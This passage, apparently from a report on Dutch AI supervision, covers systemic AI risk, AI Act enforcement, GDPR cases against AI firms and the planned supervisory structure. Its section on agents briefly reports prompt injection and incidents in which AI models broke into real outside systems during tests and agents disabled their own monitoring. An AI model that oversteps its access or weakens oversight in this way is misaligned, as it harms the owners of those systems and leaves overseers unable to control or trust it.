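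The AP also argued that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is hard to enforce for general chatbots, because the Act's list covers systems *intended* to influence how people vote, and the makers can say they never intended their chatbots for that purpose.

### How a small fault becomes a systemic risk

The sixth edition treats such distorted advice as a possible threat to democracy as a whole. The DCA uses "systemic risk" for any threat to society or an entire sector, and focuses mainly on how ordinary, manageable faults grow into such threats.

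One risk is concentration, where many organisations depend on the same AI system. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero. If all ten hospitals use the same system, it is 1 percent. The average number of hospitals affected is the same, but when a shared system fails, patients cannot turn to another of the ten. Dependence on a foreign supplier adds a political risk. The DCA's example is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which it says could carry out only basic tasks after American sanctions affected its mail servers.

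Separate systems can also fail together if they work similarly. On 10 October 2025, after news about US-China trade, many trading algorithms sold cryptocurrency at once. Their sales lowered the price, which triggered more sales. About $7 billion in value disappeared in 40 minutes, $3.2 billion of it in the first minute.

The DCA compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes. An investment fund had used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion in futures, which are contracts to trade later at a set price. In the DCA's account, the sales pushed down the price and the algorithm responded by selling more. The American regulators who investigated the crash said the algorithm ignored the price and tied its sales to trading volume instead. Other automated traders quickly resold the contracts to each other, which raised the volume, so the algorithm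 sold even faster. In both accounts, a simple rule did great damage because other systems reacted to it, and a pause in trading ended the loop.

A slower feedback loop can arise when developers train an AI model on text that earlier models produced. Small errors can accumulate, so that the model reflects reality less accurately. In recruitment, a feedback loop can reinforce a bias, and if many employers use the same system, it disadvantages the same people at all of them.

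The DCA proposes three lines of defence:

1. **Remove the threat.** Supervisors and ministries study where dependence is growing and politicians reduce it, because a single organisation cannot change the structure of a market.
2. **Make systems more resilient.** Developers build in safety from the design stage, with the help of technical standards.
3. **Limit the damage.** Organisations stop or isolate a failing system and switch to an alternative, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading.

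The DCA is encouraged by the example of banking, where years of work by supervisors, legislators and banks reduced several systemic risks. But financial supervisors can impose binding requirements on banks, while for AI in general the DCA can only call on others to act. Its plan also does not specify who would pay for spare systems or who would decide that a sector depends too much on one supplier.

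### Is the AI Act's threshold in the wrong place?

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but only for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objects that this measure ignores the setting in which people use a system. A flash-trading algorithm needs very little computing power but can still disrupt a market.

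The example is sound, but it does not show that the threshold is wrong. A trading algorithm is not a general-purpose model, so it would remain outside these rules even if the threshold were zero. The legislators defined the risk by what advanced models can do, and used computing power as a quick way to find them. The European Commission, which supervises these models, can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. The DCA's summary of the law leaves out these criteria.

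The remaining objection is to the scope of the law. The AI Act sets requirements for simpler AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it applies them to each provider and system separately. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks, and financial law has its own rules for trading algorithms. Outside these areas, hardly anyone has to check whether half a sector relies on the same simple software. The DCA is right about that gap, and lowering the threshold would not close it.

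### Agents

AI agents can carry out tasks by themselves, such as operating a browser, sending emails or making payments. In the sixth edition, the DCA described most uses as experimental but expected agents to spread quickly because companies were building them into browsers and operating systems. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because it may delete files or send money to the wrong person. To be useful, it also needs access to private data such as a calendar.

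The DCA worries most about agents that react to each other. In its main scenario, several agents manage cloud computing and respond to a disruption by moving capacity at the same time. Each move makes sense alone, but together they cause more failures, and nobody can see enough of the whole situation to step in. The DCA therefore wants human approval for critical decisions, built-in ways to stop an agent, tests that simulate chain reactions, and an up-to-date record of what each agent may do. It also suggests limiting agents' access to outside sources, since there is no robust defence against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in a web page or email.

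This picture dates from late 2025, and incidents disclosed since then support the part about single agents. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems in four tests meant to be simulations. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety controls. Neither case involved the kind of chain reaction between agents that the DCA fears.

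On 12 February 2026, the AP warned about the security of agents such as OpenClaw, an experimental assistant that was quickly becoming popular. State Secretary Aerdts repeated the warning in April in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026), advising people not to use such agents on systems with confidential data. She explained that the AI Act covers agents through its rules for high-risk uses, the duty to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and the requirements for the underlying models. A 2025 government survey had found no signs that public bodies frequently used autonomous assistants.

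### What the AP did under privacy law

The AP's powers over AI companies depend heavily on where a company is based. Under the GDPR, a company with a head office in the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where that office is. For many large technology companies, that country is Ireland.

**OpenAI.** In June 2023 the AP asked OpenAI whether it trained its models on ChatGPT users' questions, how it handled personal data from the internet, and whether it could correct or delete false statements about people. OpenAI had no EU head office at the time, so each national authority could act. Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT that spring. In May 2024 the European taskforce on ChatGPT stated in its preliminary report that OpenAI could not excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance was technically impossible. By then OpenAI had set up its European head office in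 Dublin, and the Irish authority had taken the lead on later matters. The AP itself has announced no fine or order against OpenAI.

In May 2024 the AP published guidance on scraping, the automatic collection of information from the internet, which developers use to gather training data. It concluded that scraping by companies and private individuals is almost always illegal, because it nearly always captures personal data and the people involved have rarely agreed to it. Posting something publicly does not count as permission. The AP said some narrow uses could be legal, such as a company following news about itself.

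Critics objected mainly to the AP's view that a purely commercial interest could never be a "legitimate interest", the most plausible legal ground for scraping without consent. In October 2024 the European Court of Justice rejected that view in a case about the Dutch tennis association, which the AP had fined for selling members' data to sponsors. A commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful, the company needs the data for it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. In December the European privacy authorities applied the same kind of test to AI models. The guidance was therefore too strict on this point, but the court did not make large-scale scraping lawful. A developer still has to justify collecting data about millions of people without their knowledge, including sensitive data such as their health or religion.

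**Clearview AI**, an American company, scraped photos of faces from the internet and built a database of more than 30 billion images, which police forces can search for a match. In September 2024 the AP announced a fine of €30.5 million and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. It found that Clearview had no legal ground for the database, had used biometric data unlawfully and had not properly informed people. Because Clearview has no office in the EU, the AP could act without waiting for another authority.

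The same fact makes the money hard to collect. Clearview lost the right to appeal because it did not object in time, but it called the decision unenforceable. There is no public sign that it has paid. In October 2025, the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, accusing it of ignoring the European fines. The AP said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and it warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview is also illegal.

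In August 2024 the AP warned employers about chatbots after receiving several reports of data breaches. In one case, an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. In another, someone at a telecom company had entered a file with customers' addresses. Such information goes to the chatbot's provider, which may store it or use it for training. If employees enter personal data against their employer's rules, it is a data breach, which the employer often has to report. Even if the employer allows it, it may still break privacy law. The AP advised employers to make clear agreements with staff about which data, if any, they may enter.

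Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the AP gave a similar warning to users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025. More recently, the AP has focused on criminals who use AI. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico’s rond phishing en datalekken* (2026) reports 1,742 account takeovers in 2025, up from 607 a year earlier, nearly all of them after phishing. The AP expects AI to increase the number further, but the figures do not show how many of these attacks involved AI.

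The AP works with the consumer authority ACM on customer service chatbots, since a bad one can break both privacy and consumer rules. On 2 October 2025 they expressed concern that companies were replacing phone numbers and email addresses with chatbots that often gave poor or wrong answers (bz.nl, *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*, 2025). According to the ACM, they then asked companies, researchers and consumers about their experiences and planned to consult on draft guidelines in the summer.

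In April 2025 Meta said it would train its AI on the public posts of adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. The AP called on people who did not want this to object before 27 May, because data are very hard to remove from a model after training. The Irish authority, which had the lead, had asked Meta to pause an earlier version of the plan in 2024 but let the training go ahead after Meta made changes. The GDPR allows other authorities to take temporary measures in urgent cases, but the AP did not. Its call helped users who heard about it in time, but they had to object themselves, and an objection did not stop Meta from using other people's posts that mentioned them.

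Dutch organisations can sometimes achieve more in court. In 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the Digital Services Act because users could not easily choose a timeline without profiling or keep that setting. The AP and the ACM had no authority over Meta in this case, but a Dutch judge did and ordered the company to change its apps or pay up to €5 million.

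## The directorate's part in supervising the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each country decides who enforces most of it. Each must appoint market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can force them off the market, and bodies that approve outside certifiers. It must also name a central contact point, list the authorities that protect fundamental rights, and set up a test environment, or "sandbox", for developers. The Netherlands published its list of fundamental rights authorities in autumn 2024 but missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for the appointments.

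### The 2024 advice

The government asked the DCA and the RDI to design the Dutch system with the other supervisors. They sent three letters between November 2023 and November 2024. The last, AP and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), completes the design.

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The second is AI for about 30 uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education and policing. The advice recommends that current supervisors keep responsibility for the products and that the AP supervise most of the other uses.

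| Part of the Act | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial firms |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | AP; financial supervisors for financial firms |
| Recruitment, education, public benefits, biometrics, emergency calls | AP |
| Policing, migration, elections | AP |
| Credit scores, life and health insurance | AFM and central bank; AP outside the financial sector |
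| Critical infrastructure | RDI and the transport inspectorate |
| AI in regulated products | The five existing product supervisors |

To supervise AI in schools and workplaces, each sector inspectorate would have needed a wider mandate and its own AI specialists. The inspectorates know how schools and workplaces use AI, but a market surveillance authority also has to deal with developers, importers and distributors, who may sell the same software in several sectors. Wolfsen argued in a statement from the RDI (2024) that pooling this expertise was more efficient and would let the AP keep an overview of companies active in several sectors. For policing and migration, the Act requires a privacy authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

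The sector inspectorates would keep all their powers and have a say in the AP's priorities. To show why, the advice describes a system that nearly all secondary schools use to assess pupils, which turns out to break the Act's requirements and may discriminate. The AP could order the maker to recall and repair it, but schools would suddenly be without it, so the AP and the education inspectorate would have to plan the intervention together. The AP and RDI asked for a legal basis for sharing information and for a cooperation agreement that also covers disagreements. They would coordinate supervision, but each authority would keep final responsibility for its own field.

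### The cabinet's version and the objections

On 20 April 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), the cabinet announced that it would largely follow the advice. It proposed ten market surveillance authorities, with the RDI as the contact point. The main change is that the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the chair of the highest general administrative court, rather than the AP, would supervise AI in the judiciary, in order to protect judges' independence.

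Inside the AP, supervision of the AI Act would be separate from privacy supervision and equal to it. One board member would be responsible for AI Act supervision and would have to consent to every decision under the Act. The cabinet has not specified how much of this work the DCA would do. The advice cited the DCA's expertise as one reason for the AP's new role, but investigating and fining companies would differ from the DCA's present work.

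Five parties responded with questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The VVD asked why the cabinet wanted to spread supervision over so many bodies. D66, the CDA and JA21 worried that the ten supervisors would interpret the Act differently, and JA21 asked who would take the lead where their powers overlap. The advice leaves such conflicts to the cooperation agreement, which will work only as long as the supervisors are willing to compromise.

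The CDA also asked whether the AP could handle such a broad task on top of its existing work. This concern is in tension with the first, since fewer authorities would probably leave the AP with even more work.

The AFM supports much of the draft but objects to how it divides powers between the AFM and the central bank. In Dutch financial supervision, the AFM oversees how firms treat customers, and the central bank checks whether they are financially sound. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026) argues that the draft departs from this model and so hinders effective supervision.

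### Where the law and the money stand

The draft law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, was open for public comment for six weeks from 20 April. It adds no Dutch requirements to those in the Act, as the legal publisher Conventus Law noted. The economic ministry's Directie Digitale Economie planned to take a revised version to the cabinet around the summer, and then to the Council of State for advice. In August the AP was still only the intended supervisor. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the bill has reached parliament.

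The cabinet had accepted that the law would be late because it wanted to design the supervision carefully. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. The companion app that told the DCA's tester it was "100% real" would now probably break that duty. But until Dutch law appoints the AP, it cannot use the Act's powers against such an app.

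For now, the AP can use its powers under the GDPR and part of the Digital Services Act. It can act against a banned practice that also violates privacy law, as it did when it fined Clearview for scraping photos of faces. As a listed fundamental rights authority, it can also request documents that the AI Act requires from makers of high-risk systems, but this right will be of little use until those makers have to produce them.

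The funding is not settled either. In April, after the sixth RAN had raised the problem, the cabinet wrote that the supervisors were still calculating their costs and might get extra money or have to shift it from other tasks. The left-wing party PRO thought the new work would realistically cost considerably more. The cabinet says it can submit the legislation only once the money has been found, so a funding dispute could delay it further. Monterie pointed out that the planned budget cuts come just as the AP faces a heavy extra task.

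### A recruitment tool in the proposed system

Suppose a municipality wants to buy a game that ranks job applicants, after the draft has become law and the high-risk rules apply.

The supplier must manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The supplier itself may then declare that the tool complies. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometrics can require an outside certifier, so the first independent check of a recruitment game may come after it is sold.

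The municipality must assess the effects on fundamental rights, tell applicants about the system and assign competent staff to oversee it. A private company that uses the same game to hire its own staff usually doesn't have to do the rights assessment, even if it rejects just as many people.

If the labour inspectorate then finds that older applicants score suspiciously low, it can examine the employer under its own powers and alert the AP. The AP can demand the supplier's documentation. The draft would also allow AP inspectors to access the tool under a false identity, so that the supplier cannot show them a special version. Without such powers an outsider can learn little, as the DCA found when it tested an assessment tool.

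The AP could order the supplier to correct or withdraw the game, which would help applicants at every employer that uses it. The maximum fine would generally be €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the game also inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, it would be banned, and the maximum fine would rise to €35 million or 7 percent. A rejected applicant could complain to the AP, ask the municipality to explain the tool's role in the decision, and take a discrimination complaint to the Institute for Human Rights.

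In December 2026 most of this is still a plan. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) can check how the municipality and the supplier handle applicants' data, but the supplier does not yet have to meet the Act's product requirements. The AP said it would use 2026 to clarify these requirements for developers, inform applicants of their rights and learn more about which tools are in use.

### Calls for input on the bans and on human intervention

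The DCA began asking for help interpreting the bans before they took effect. Its first call, in September 2024, concerned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. A call in October covered emotion recognition at work and in education, and later calls covered social scoring and predictions that a person will commit a crime.

Those who answered the call on emotion recognition included the American privacy organisation EPIC and Amnesty International, both strong critics of the technology. Respondents raised questions about definitions, such as how to distinguish an emotion from a physical state. The Act treats tiredness as a physical state, for instance, so a camera that detects whether a lorry driver is tired does not recognise an emotion. The AP concluded that the ban needed more clarification.

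The AP could not settle such questions alone, because the ban has to mean the same across the EU. Guidelines published by the European Commission in February 2025 extend the workplace ban to job applicants, but exclude software that infers emotions only from the content of written text, because such text is not biometric data. An employer may not use software to detect nervousness in an applicant's face, but the ban does not stop it from using software to look for enthusiasm in the application letter. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the ban.

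In March 2025 the AP also consulted the public on when human intervention in an algorithm's decision is meaningful. Under the GDPR, a decision can count as fully automated even if an employee formally approves it. In its draft guidance, the AP explains that the employee must make a real contribution to the decision. An employee who has only seconds per file, does not understand the algorithm's score or sees only a red warning on the screen will tend to follow the algorithm. Organisations therefore have to look at working conditions and software design as well as the employee's formal authority.

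This guidance interprets the GDPR, so the AP can already enforce the underlying rule. The AI Act also requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits and override it.

### AI literacy

Since February 2025, article 4 of the Act has required organisations that make or use AI to ensure that their staff know enough about it. The AP's guidance of January 2025 turns this into a cycle of four steps:

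1. **Identify.** List the organisation's AI systems, the risks of each, and who works with them. Find out what these people already know.
2. **Set goals.** Decide what each group needs to learn, starting with the riskiest systems, and who is responsible. A recruiter, for example, should know that a tool may be biased or overlook important information about a candidate.
3. **Carry out.** Train staff and make AI literacy part of the organisation's policy.
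4. **Evaluate.** Check whether the goals have been met, and return to the first step when systems or staff change.

The approach sensibly ties training to actual risks, and a single online course for everyone would not satisfy it. It is only guidance, so organisations may meet the duty in another way.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to lift the duty from organisations and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. The European privacy authorities, including the AP, advised against this. The Dutch draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* of April 2026, written during the negotiations, appoints the AP, the AFM and the central bank to supervise article 4. They could enforce the article with an order but could not impose a fine for breaching it. Even without article 4, organisations that use high-risk AI would have to assign trained people to oversee it.

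### The sandbox

The sandbox is meant for providers who are developing an AI system and do not know how to comply with the Act. All Dutch market surveillance authorities would run it together, for all sectors. A participant would get legal and technical advice, but no computing power or data.

The authority that would later supervise a system would also guide its developer. Under the draft, each authority may limit how many applications it accepts in a given period, and the minister may set admission criteria and fees. D66 asked how start-ups without legal staff would get in. The Act helps somewhat by giving small companies priority and normally exempting them from fees.

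The sandbox does not suspend any rules, which probably answers the VVD's question about whether the whole country could become one. Participants remain liable for harm to others, but they cannot be fined under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. A developer who wants to reuse personal data must meet strict conditions, and the AP would advise on whether those conditions are met.

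The Act originally required a sandbox by August 2026. As of early December there is no sign that the Dutch one has opened, and the law that would regulate it is not in force.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The requirements for the listed high-risk uses were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the standards are supposed to turn them into tests and procedures. Without the standards, a small supplier would have to guess what would meet the requirements and might have to redo the work later.

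The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the lack of progress worrying and warned that prolonged uncertainty could harm the economy and lead to incidents. Organisations still did not know how to classify their systems or what to document, so the authority wanted preparations to speed up regardless of the new date.

The lack of standards and supervisors, which had already lowered two of the DCA's control ratings, is also the best argument for a delay, since the rules would have been hard to follow and enforce without them. But a delay does not solve these problems by itself, and it has a lasting drawback. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Each extra month therefore lets suppliers sell more recruitment tools to private employers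 under the old rules.

The EU set new fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bans stayed in force, and the Commission began enforcing its part of the Act on 2 August 2026, when new transparency duties also took effect (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*).

In August 2026 the AP advised organisations to start practising for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which becomes compulsory in December 2027. Public bodies and companies that provide public services, such as health care or public transport, will have to carry out the assessment when they use most kinds of high-risk AI. So will organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

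Before using the system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who will be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and then report the results of this assessment to the supervisor. The assessment supplements the one the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, and also covers other rights, such as equal treatment and access to housing.

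According to Monterie, the AP invited organisations to join, by 21 September, a pilot in which they could try the European reporting template and get feedback. The pilot is also useful practice for the AP, which will have to deal with the reports.

### What stays outside the AP's reach

Even with the new law, the AP would not supervise the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Commission does that through its AI Office. If the same company makes both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office can supervise the chatbot too. Under the AI Act, the AP could therefore do little more than alert the Commission about the voting advice that the DCA found unreliable.

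AP and RDI still see an important role for national supervisors. The AI Office has limited authority over some open-source models, and there are too many models to test them all. National supervisors may be the first to notice when a model causes problems in a hospital or school, and they can ask the AI Office for information or an investigation. PRO doubted whether the Commission was independent enough for its supervisory role, because AI rules had become a subject of its negotiations with the United States.

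The AP likewise supervises only part of the Digital Services Act. The ACM is the main Dutch supervisor, while the AP's part includes the limits on advertising based on profiling. The AP also planned to check whether job platforms meet the law's transparency requirements. That check will not cover the whole market, because a platform is supervised mainly by the country where it is established, and the Commission has a leading role for the largest platforms. LinkedIn, which featured in the DCA's findings on job advertisements, is based in Ireland and is one of those largest platforms.
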